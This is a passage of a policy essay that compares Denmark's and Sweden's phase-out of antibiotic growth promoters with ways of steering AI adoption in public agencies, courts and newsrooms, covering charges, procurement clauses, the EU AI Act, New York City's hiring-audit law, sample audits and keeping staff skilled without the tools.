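Denmark at first restricted antimicrobial growth promoters one drug at a time. Researchers had found bacteria in farm animals that could survive vancomycin, then one of the last drugs that worked against some hospital infections. Farmers didn't use vancomycin, but they did use a close relative, avoparcin, which Denmark banned in 1995. Total use of growth promoters kept rising until 1998, presumably because farmers switched to those that were still legal. Producers then voluntarily stopped using growth promoters in chickens and fattening pigs. *Effect of discontinued use of antimicrobial growth promoters* reports that the council that agreed to this for pigs represented over 95% of the country's pig producers. By the end of 1999, producers had phased out the drugs for younger pigs too.

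*Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that Denmark set up in 1995 to monitor resistance in animals, food and people. Vancomycin resistance in chickens fell steeply, to under 3% of samples of one gut bacterium in 2005, but in pigs it hardly changed for several years. The pigs' bacteria carried the gene for vancomycin resistance on the same piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to tylosin, a drug farmers were still using. Tylosin use therefore preserved both genes, and vancomycin resistance in pigs dropped only after tylosin use did.

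Between 1996 and 2003, total antibiotic use in Danish animals fell by 35%, but veterinarians' prescriptions for sick animals roughly doubled, according to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*. If total use was 100 in 1996 and the 65 that remained in 2003 was all treatment, then treatment started at about 33 and growth promoters at about 67. The increase in treatment therefore offset nearly half of the growth promoters that farmers had stopped feeding, though some of the increase reflects a growing number of pigs. According to an article in the magazine Choices, the exchange may even have done harm, because doctors rely more on the drugs that replaced the growth promoters than on the growth promoters themselves, which is a serious objection to measuring success in tonnes.

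Danish officials responded by tightening control over prescriptions. In 1995 they had already capped the profit veterinarians could make from selling antibiotics. In 2010 they introduced a "Yellow Card" for farms that used more than about twice the average amount. Owners of these farms had to produce a plan to cut their use and could face unannounced inspections at their own expense. Use per pig fell by 25% between 2009 and 2011, according to a joint opinion of the European medicines and food safety agencies, EMA and EFSA. This kind of control is feasible partly because few people write the prescriptions. PIG-PARADIGM's *Impact for veterinarians, decision makers and authorities on veterinary regulation* (2026) reports that about 70 specialized veterinarians prescribe all the antibiotics for some 30 million Danish pigs a year. Even so, resistance in bacteria from pigs was still rising in 2024,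 according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025).

#### The rest of Europe

Sweden nearly lost its ban on antibiotic growth promoters when it joined the European Union in 1995, because single-market rules allowed them. The EU asked for scientific evidence, which Sweden gathered while lobbying the other member states to adopt the ban. The EU banned avoparcin, then four more drugs in 1999, and all remaining antibiotic growth promoters from January 2006, 37 years after the Swann committee reported. A common rule protects farmers from competitors who still use the drugs, but it can't stop resistant bacteria from arriving on imported meat. Hammerum and colleagues found that imported pork and chicken carried more resistant bacteria than Danish meat did.

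The evidence that such policies work is plentiful but fairly weak. In *Interventions to reduce antimicrobial use in livestock*, Emdin, Strong and colleagues (2026) found 40 evaluations of government policies around the world, 34 of which reported a fall in use or resistance. But 37 of the 40 only compared results before and after the policy, without a comparison group of similar farms outside it. One of the better evaluations found that resistance in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, barely changed after US poultry farmers lost access to the drug enrofloxacin in 2005, so removing a cause does not always reverse its effect.

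### What the three cases had in common

All three changes came decades after the technology spread, so the second problem in Collingridge's dilemma, that established technologies are hard to control, can sometimes be overcome. People could change a technology in wide use when they could measure its harm, had a substitute or could expect one, and could act through a few producers or an existing association.

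In each case, the harm could be measured. Railroads could see the cost of the gauge break in their accounts, and scientists can measure CFCs in an air sample from anywhere. Sweden had national figures for antibiotic sales from 1980, before the ban. It acted on measurements of antibiotic use and resistance in animals, while researchers still disputed whether farm antibiotics were harming patients.

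Auditors can measure some of the harm from AI in the same way. They can count invented citations in court filings or wrong refusals of food aid, and they can test caseworkers without the chatbot to see whether they have lost their skill. Scientists can measure ozone with a single reading, but nobody can do that for AI's effect on a whole institution. Governments also lack even the simpler figure of how much people use AI, though Sweden had a usage figure for what its pharmacies sold. The US inventory counts projects, and a detector's estimate for newspapers doesn't cover research or editing. The companies that supply the tools know how many requests each customer sends, just as Swedish pharmacies knew what they sold, but the pharmacies were legally required to report it.

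The substitute refrigerant cooled food as well as the old one, so refrigerator owners lost little. Pig farmers had a harder time because their substitute was a different way of working, with separate age groups, cleaning routines and vaccination. Johansson and others had shown before the vote that this could be done.

An office that wants to stop using one AI model can buy another, as federal agencies did in 2026, but that helps only if the harm comes from the particular model. If the harm is that clerks stop learning the rules, a rival's chatbot will cause it too. A tool with a different design is a more likely substitute. In the Turkish school trial, the chatbot that gave hints did almost no damage to students' exam results, and a benefits tool that checks a clerk's decision instead of writing it might similarly preserve the clerk's skill. Like the first replacements for CFCs, such tools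 could reduce the harm without ending it, and someone would still have to persuade offices to choose the slower tool.

Some earlier technologies were easier to steer because they had few producers or an existing association. The ozone treaty worked through a small number of chemical companies, and Danish pig farmers could agree because one council represented nearly all of them. AI also has large suppliers, and a change by one of them could reach millions of office workers in a week. But they have less control than the CFC makers had, because rivals can match a leading model within months and some models are free to download, whereas making CFCs required a chemical plant. The chemical companies also had a replacement to sell, while an AI company would sell less if its customers decided to do more of the work themselves.

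Adopters are more organized in some institutions than in others. The White House budget office oversees federal agencies. Federal judges share an administrative office, but each judge still sets the rules for their own chambers. The NewsGuild represents some American journalists, but most don't belong to a union. People who use chatbots to file lawsuits have no association.

### One tool for the good and the harm

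AI differs most from the first two cases in that its harms are harder to remove without losing its benefits. The southern railroads lost nothing by giving up 5-foot track, and a refrigerator doesn't need the chlorine that destroys ozone. A chatbot's ability to write a fluent page in seconds helps a tenant describe a broken heater to a court, but it also helps a lawyer file a motion that cites made-up cases.

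Antibiotics are the closest parallel, since the drug that saves a sick piglet also favors resistant bacteria. Governments couldn't ban the drugs, so they let farmers treat disease with a prescription but prohibited feeding the drugs to animals for growth. Some use then shifted to prescribed treatment, as the Danish figures show, and officials had to regulate that as well.

Rules about AI in government would probably have the same problem. Suppose an agency forbids clerks to let a chatbot decide a claim but allows them to ask it for a summary of the file. A clerk with 57 cases a week reads "income exceeds the limit" in the summary and refuses the claim. She has followed the rule, but the chatbot has in effect decided. If the agency keeps logs of its official tool, an inspector could learn something from them, but not whether she had opened the file. If she had used her own phone, the agency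 would have no log.

The Danish controls applied to about 70 prescribers, each of whom had to sign for the drugs. In an office with chatbots, every employee decides when to use one, and a restriction would reach them only through software that the office controls or supervisors who read the work. The Swedish figures suggest that it also helps to reduce demand. Sales of drugs for treatment stayed at their old level for years after the ban and fell only as farms had fewer sick animals. In a benefits office, reducing demand might mean giving clerks caseloads they can get through by reading the files.

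## Which means of steering still work

Denmark could steer antibiotic use through about 70 veterinarians. But no regulator can watch every clerk with a phone, so most means of steering AI use act on the conditions under which clerks use it, such as the tool's price, suppliers' terms of sale, or how long an agency may keep using it.

### Price

In the model of the 100 newsrooms, each adopter gains 3 units minus 0.05 for every other adopter, so about 61 adopt and the total gain is zero. If a regulator charges each adopter 1.5 units, adoption stops at the 31st newsroom, which gains 1.5 before the charge and nothing after it. The total gain is then 46.5, the highest possible. The charge works because the 31st newsroom reduces the gain of each of the 30 earlier adopters by 0.05, or 1.5 in all, a loss its editor would otherwise ignore.

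The newsrooms receive none of this gain, because 31 charges of 1.5 also come to 46.5. If the regulator divides the money equally among all 100 newsrooms, whether or not they adopt, each gets 0.465 and their incentives to adopt don't change. If the treasury keeps the money, editors could fairly complain that the charge has done nothing for them.

The regulator can set the charge somewhat wrong and still achieve more than half of the best total. A charge of 0.5 leaves 51 adopters and a total of 25.5, and a charge of 2.5 leaves 11 adopters and a total of 27.5.

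A regulator may also have authority over only some of the newsrooms, such as those in one state. The others then adopt AI as if there were no charge.

| Newsrooms covered by the charge | Adopters | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | 61 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 42.0 |
| 70 or more | 30 or 31 | 46.5 |

If the charge covers half of the newsrooms, the 50 uncovered ones adopt and gain 0.55 each. A covered newsroom that joined them would gain 0.5 and pay 1.5, so it doesn't adopt. Partial coverage can therefore still help, and covering 70 newsrooms works as well as covering all 100. But covering 39 or fewer achieves nothing, because enough newsrooms remain uncovered for 61 to adopt, as many as would without the charge.

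This model is favorable to the covered newsrooms because it assumes they lose nothing by staying out. Among the 21 newspapers, though, each paper that adopted gained 10 and made every other paper lose 1. If a charge stops ten of them from adopting, the other 11 break even and the ten lose 11 each. Without the charge, all 21 would have adopted and lost 10 each. The charge leaves the region as a whole better off, but the ten papers it stops lose more than they would without it, so they have good reason to lobby against it.

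Small charges can change habits where someone can count each use. After Ireland put a 15-cent charge on plastic shopping bags in 2002, their use fell by over 90%. Shops could collect that charge at the till, but people often use AI without buying anything. A charge on paid services could push a clerk to the free version on her phone, or a newspaper to a model it downloads and runs itself. A charge by volume would also fall on the wrong uses, because summarizing 10,000 pages takes far more computing than inventing one quotation.

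In the United States, a charge on newsrooms alone would probably be unlawful. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, partly because it singled out the press and partly because an exemption left a few large papers paying most of it. A charge on all business users of AI would be more likely to survive in court, but it would have to suit newsrooms, banks and dentists alike.

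### What suppliers may sell

A large buyer can change the terms for every office that buys through it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) circulated a draft contract clause for AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, and the clause barred suppliers from using components that foreign entities had made or controlled. Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) called that ban too broad and asked GSA to exempt incidental uses, such as AI features in ordinary office software. A June revision capped what suppliers would pay for removing a system and gave them a chance to fix problems before losing a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

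More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models that other companies make. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut out free models because it put duties on publishers who have no contract with the government and never see its data. More than 230 companies had signed a letter in July arguing that such models help users avoid lock-in to one supplier.

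GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking is complete, and it took effect on October 19. It covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled office software, and it overrides conflicting supplier terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes two provisions that matter for steering: suppliers must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, and the government can suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems.

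The right to suspend makes a bad choice easier to undo, though ending a contract still costs money. If an agency does so because the supplier broke the contract, the supplier's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order with removal costs of $800,000, the supplier would pay at most $500,000 and the agency at least $300,000.

The notice of changes would warn offices when a supplier replaces the model inside their assistant, a change that no single office can easily detect. But suppliers decide whether a change is material, and they have little reason to be strict.

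An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The General Services Administration dropped the list from its final contract clause but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *Hallelujah* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label something ideological and then refuse to work with the supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the wording to pressure a supplier, though less easily than under the drafts. Defenders of decentralized adoption would recognize the danger, since one buyer's idea of bias would reach every agency at once.

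The clause has been in force for only a few weeks, so nobody can yet say whether it has changed what suppliers sell. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to write an agency's report. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) adds that no federal purchasing rule covers agencies' own use of AI to judge bids. The clause also governs only the quality of the AI tools that agencies buy, not how much agencies use AI.

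#### Defaults

Defaults affect how much people use something. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 on an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Of those employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up, although both groups were free to choose whether to take part.

An office could require a clerk to enter her own decision before she sees the AI's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs of this kind made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which may explain why suppliers don't ship them. A buyer or regulator would have to insist on them, and a clerk with 57 cases a week would look for a way to turn the safeguard off.

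#### Liability and insurance

Liability makes an adopter pay for harm it does to others. Suppose an AI tool saves a publisher $20,000 a year and does $50,000 of damage to other people. If those people recover 30% of their losses, the publisher pays $15,000 and keeps the tool. If they recover half, it pays $25,000 and is better off without it.

How much victims recover depends on whether they can show what happened. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger who had kept a screenshot of its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement refunds. Someone who loses food aid because a clerk misread an AI summary has no such record. Liability also hardly reaches two of the three institutions, because American judges are immune from damages for their rulings and the federal government has only partly waived its immunity from lawsuits. Liability works better against newspapers,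 because someone defamed by an invented quotation knows which paper printed it.

Insurers can weaken this pressure by paying the claims, or strengthen it by refusing to. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. Insurers could add them to general business policies from January 2026. A publisher with such an exclusion has more reason to check what its tools write. But if it doesn't check and can't pay the damages itself, anyone it harms may get nothing.

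### Duties on the people who use the tool

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on *deployers*, the organizations that use AI systems, as well as on the companies that make them. Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include tools for deciding who gets public benefits and tools that help judges research and interpret the law. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires a deployer of such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it appears to pose a risk. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

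That last rule gives public bodies a point of decision that a free chatbot otherwise lacks. None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and courts, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

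The same regulation exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged tool to new customers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Suppliers therefore have a reason to get tools onto the market before December 2027. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The exemption may matter most for older scoring software, because companies change their chatbots too often for them to stay exempt for long.

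The Act is also poorly suited to clerks who use AI on their own initiative. A general chatbot isn't high-risk until someone uses it for a high-risk purpose, and an organization that does so takes on the heavier duties of a maker. A clerk could, without anyone else knowing, make her agency subject to those duties by asking a chatbot whether a claim qualifies.

Even a well-run organization can comply mostly on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies will point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer with the authority to intervene and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The EU has also loosened a duty that already applied to all deployers, who used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now must take measures to support that understanding.

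Since August 2, 2026, publishers have had to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human exercised editorial control over it, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. In principle, this helps with the kind of nondisclosure that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers, because an outlet is at less of a disadvantage for disclosing AI use if its rivals must do the same. But the exception for editorial control is wide enough to cover most newsrooms that have an editor, so the effect depends on how closely a person has to read a story for the exception to apply. Researchers could run an AI-text detector on European papers from before and after August 2026 to see whether labels have become more common.

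#### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. Before a department uses software to make, or help make, a decision about someone, officials must complete a questionnaire on the software's likely effects and publish the result. The score puts the system on one of four levels. At the two highest, a person must make the final decision. A senior official is responsible for completing the assessment, which is close to Dennis Thompson's proposal to appoint people to answer for how an organization works.

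The directive requires someone to ask questions before launch, when a department can still easily change its mind. But it applies only to projects, so a clerk who asks a chatbot about a file doesn't have to fill in the questionnaire. Departments have published a few dozen assessments since 2020, while the government's first register of AI systems, published in November 2025, had about 400 entries. Many of those systems probably don't affect decisions about individuals, so the gap doesn't show that departments broke the rule.

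#### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell applicants about the tool. Five months later, in a study published as *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

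These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. An employer without an audit might have ignored the law, use no such tool or have concluded that its tool doesn't count, and an outsider can't tell which.

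Nearly all the published audits showed an *impact ratio* above 0.8. If software passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but an employer who publishes one risks a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which can be less than a lawsuit would cost. So employers with bad results had a good reason not to publish them, and the published audits probably make the tools look fairer than they are.

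The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the auditors found 17. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

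Some of this has changed. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, brought a more aggressive style from the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is preparing firmer rules.

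More inspectors will help with employers who plainly break the law, but not much with those who have decided that it doesn't apply to them. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement naming its screening software or stating that it has none, so that failing to file would be a breach. A state or national government could make the software companies responsible for the audits, which the city can't do when they are based elsewhere. Since Bommasani and colleagues found that one vendor's judgments of people carried over across many employers, one good audit of that vendor might be more useful than reports from hundreds of employers.

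### Rules that adopters make for themselves

In 2004 the editors of about a dozen medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly at the start. Registration made it harder to hide trials that came out badly. A single journal with such a rule might have lost good papers to its rivals. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations on the main American site rose by 73% in about five months. Congress did not make registration compulsory for most drug trials until 2007.

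The journals succeeded because researchers needed to publish in them and because an editor can check a registration number in a minute. Newspapers have neither advantage, since readers can go elsewhere and a rival can't easily check whether a story began with a chatbot. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and other groups launched in 2023, calls for people to keep control of editorial decisions, but an outlet that ignores it loses at most some respect. Union contracts have more force because an arbitrator can enforce them.

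A newspaper pact would also have to be large, since 12 of the 21 papers had to hold back before they gained anything. It should have less trouble with competition law if it covers how papers check or label AI stories rather than how much AI they use.

Licensed professions are better placed to steer how their members use AI. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who use generative AI must check its output and protect their clients' information. Courts can use such opinions to judge whether a lawyer was careful, which makes it easier to punish one who ignores them. The opinions have not stopped AI-invented citations, and they don't apply to people who represent themselves.

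Joint guidance can also help adopters who are unsure, such as the federal judge who is waiting for colleagues to finish testing generative AI. If the tests were public, hundreds of chambers could use one chambers' results. A professional body is well placed to publish them, though the members most active on this subject may be those who already like the tools.

### Counting the total

Other means of steering need a register, although a register doesn't stop anyone from using AI. The EU can't keep public bodies from using unregistered systems unless it has a register, and no government can tell whether a charge has worked without knowing how much AI was used before and after it was introduced.

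Registers that depend on agencies' own reports tend to have gaps, as the US inventory does. New York State's 2025 law requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and the state's technology office to keep a public inventory, according to Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025). New York City has reported on its algorithmic tools for years, and its March 2026 report listed a record number. As with the federal figures, this could mean that the city uses more AI or that its agencies are reporting better. State auditors found that the city still has no complete inventory and relies on what agencies choose to report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

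Random samples avoid this dependence. In the food-aid program, each state already draws a random sample of cases every month, and reviewers check whether the household got the right amount. Reviewers could also record whether AI had read the file or drafted the decision, so clerks would not have to register anything. If 30% of 1,000 sampled cases involved AI, the true share would very likely be between 27% and 33%.

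Measuring harm takes a bigger sample. Suppose 12% of the 300 cases handled with AI contain errors, compared with 8% of the 700 handled without it. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. With 4,000 cases in the same proportions, the finding would be fairly secure, but it wouldn't show that AI caused the errors, because clerks may turn to a chatbot for their hardest cases.

Reviewers can read the logs of official tools but not those on a clerk's phone. A confidential survey could estimate how many clerks use unapproved chatbots, with a variant of a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each clerk tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails say honestly whether they used an unapproved chatbot that week. If 65% answer "yes", about 50 points come from clerks who got heads. The other 15 come from the half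 who got tails, so about 30% of clerks used one that week. A "no" shows that a clerk didn't use one, which nobody needs to hide. A "yes" doesn't expose a clerk, because it may only mean that the coin came up heads.

Publishing the total could lead to more adoption, which a government might not want. Some adopters wait until enough others have gone first, like the people in Granovetter's crowd, and a headline that most judges have tried AI could lead them to adopt it too.

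### Limits in time

An expiry date shifts the work of making a case from the people who want to stop using a tool to the people who want to keep it. It can also end something that a legislature would not have voted to abolish. In the United States, a surveillance power that investigators had used to collect business records lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it.

Most reviews end in renewal, however. Colorado passed the first general *sunset law* in 1976, under which public bodies close unless the legislature renews them. About three dozen states followed, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, in part because the reviews took so much work. By the time an AI contract comes up for review, staff have used the tool for years, and the manager who would have to retrain them usually writes the review. The OpenAI deal for federal agencies ends on December 31,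 2028. That deadline would be more useful if agencies had to report by then how their staff perform without ChatGPT.

A moratorium acts earlier, while people still have their old skills. In September 2026 New York City's mayor and schools chancellor announced one on generative AI in schools, calling it the broadest in the country (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). A chancellor can order a moratorium for a school system, but nobody can order one for the newspaper industry.

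Staged introduction is a compromise between one central choice and many separate ones. In the earlier example, a central body picked a tool for 50 benefits offices with a 4% chance of a hidden fault that would take five years to undo, for an expected harm of 10 office-years. The body could instead give the tool to five offices for a year first. If they always notice a fault, the expected harm is 0.04 × 5 × 1 = 0.2 office-years. If they notice only half the time, the expected harm is about 5 office-years, the same as if the 50 offices had chosen separately and each dropped a bad tool after a year. The other 45 offices also wait a year for a tool that is probably good, which is a real loss if it helps applicants get the right answer.

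A pilot can't reveal harms that depend on how many people adopt. Giving five courts AI drafting tools would show whether the drafts are accurate, but not what happens to public trust in rulings once every court has the tools. Detecting that requires a staged rollout that continues well past the first few courts, with someone willing to stop it when 40% of courts have adopted.

#### Keeping people able to work without it

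Staff who can still do the job without AI are a reserve, like the trains that Kahn's prepaid tickets were meant to save, and maintaining that reserve may reduce output less than managers expect. Suppose a clerk closes one case an hour without a chatbot and 1.25 with it. She closes 50 cases in a 40-hour week with the chatbot, and 49 if she works four of those hours without it. The office loses 2% of its output, and the clerk can still read a file herself.

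The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the training back in 2015 because it worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The academy could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If every school had dropped the training for the same sensible reason, the Navy would have had to rebuild it from books.

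Each office has little incentive to give up the 2%. It loses the cases this week, and the benefit comes only if the tool fails or the supplier raises its price, perhaps after the manager has moved on. A newsroom that sets aside the hours might fall behind a rival that doesn't. So whoever sets the budget would probably have to impose the requirement and fund it. Four hours a week may also be too little for new staff, who have no old skill to maintain. They could start with several months of work without the tool, as the Turkish students' results suggest, or with a tool that gives hints instead of answers.

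### What each view would choose

People who think that individually sensible choices add up to harm want measures that bind everyone at once, because an office or newspaper that holds back alone achieves little. They would begin with a charge, a duty without opt-outs or a pact with penalties. The Montreal Protocol is their best precedent, and they see New York's hiring law as a warning against rules that let users decide whether they are covered. They should worry less if officials cut their use of AI once agencies pay for each use, since people who can cut back that easily aren't trapped. They would also have to reconsider if newspapers' use of AI continued to depend on who owns them rather than on what their rivals do. A few chains would then be making the decision, and a charge on every newsroom would be a poorly targeted way to influence them.

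Defenders of scattered adoption prefer measures that leave the choice with the adopter and make failures easier to notice and escape. They would choose sample audits, the right to suspend, notice of model changes and staged introduction, and would distrust any rule that imposes one design on everyone. Their argument depends on adopters making different mistakes. If the test on closed benefit cases showed offices with different suppliers wrongly refusing the same applicants, that would be strong evidence against them. So would a sample audit showing that a serious error had gone unnoticed for years in dozens of offices.

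Those who think that someone does decide would steer adoption through supplier terms, default settings, staffing budgets and named officials who must answer for them. Experiments could test whether these levers work. Suppose 70% of staff in 200 offices use an AI assistant every week, and the supplier turns it off by default in 100 of them, chosen at random, but lets staff turn it back on with one click. If use in those offices drops to 20%, the default was driving most of the use. If it drops only to 65%, the clerks want the tool, and a regulator who forced suppliers to change their settings would achieve little. To test the legislature's part in the same way, a state could hire enough caseworkers in a randomly chosen half of its offices to cut the load from 57 cases a week to 40, then see whether the clerks there still ask a chatbot to read the files.
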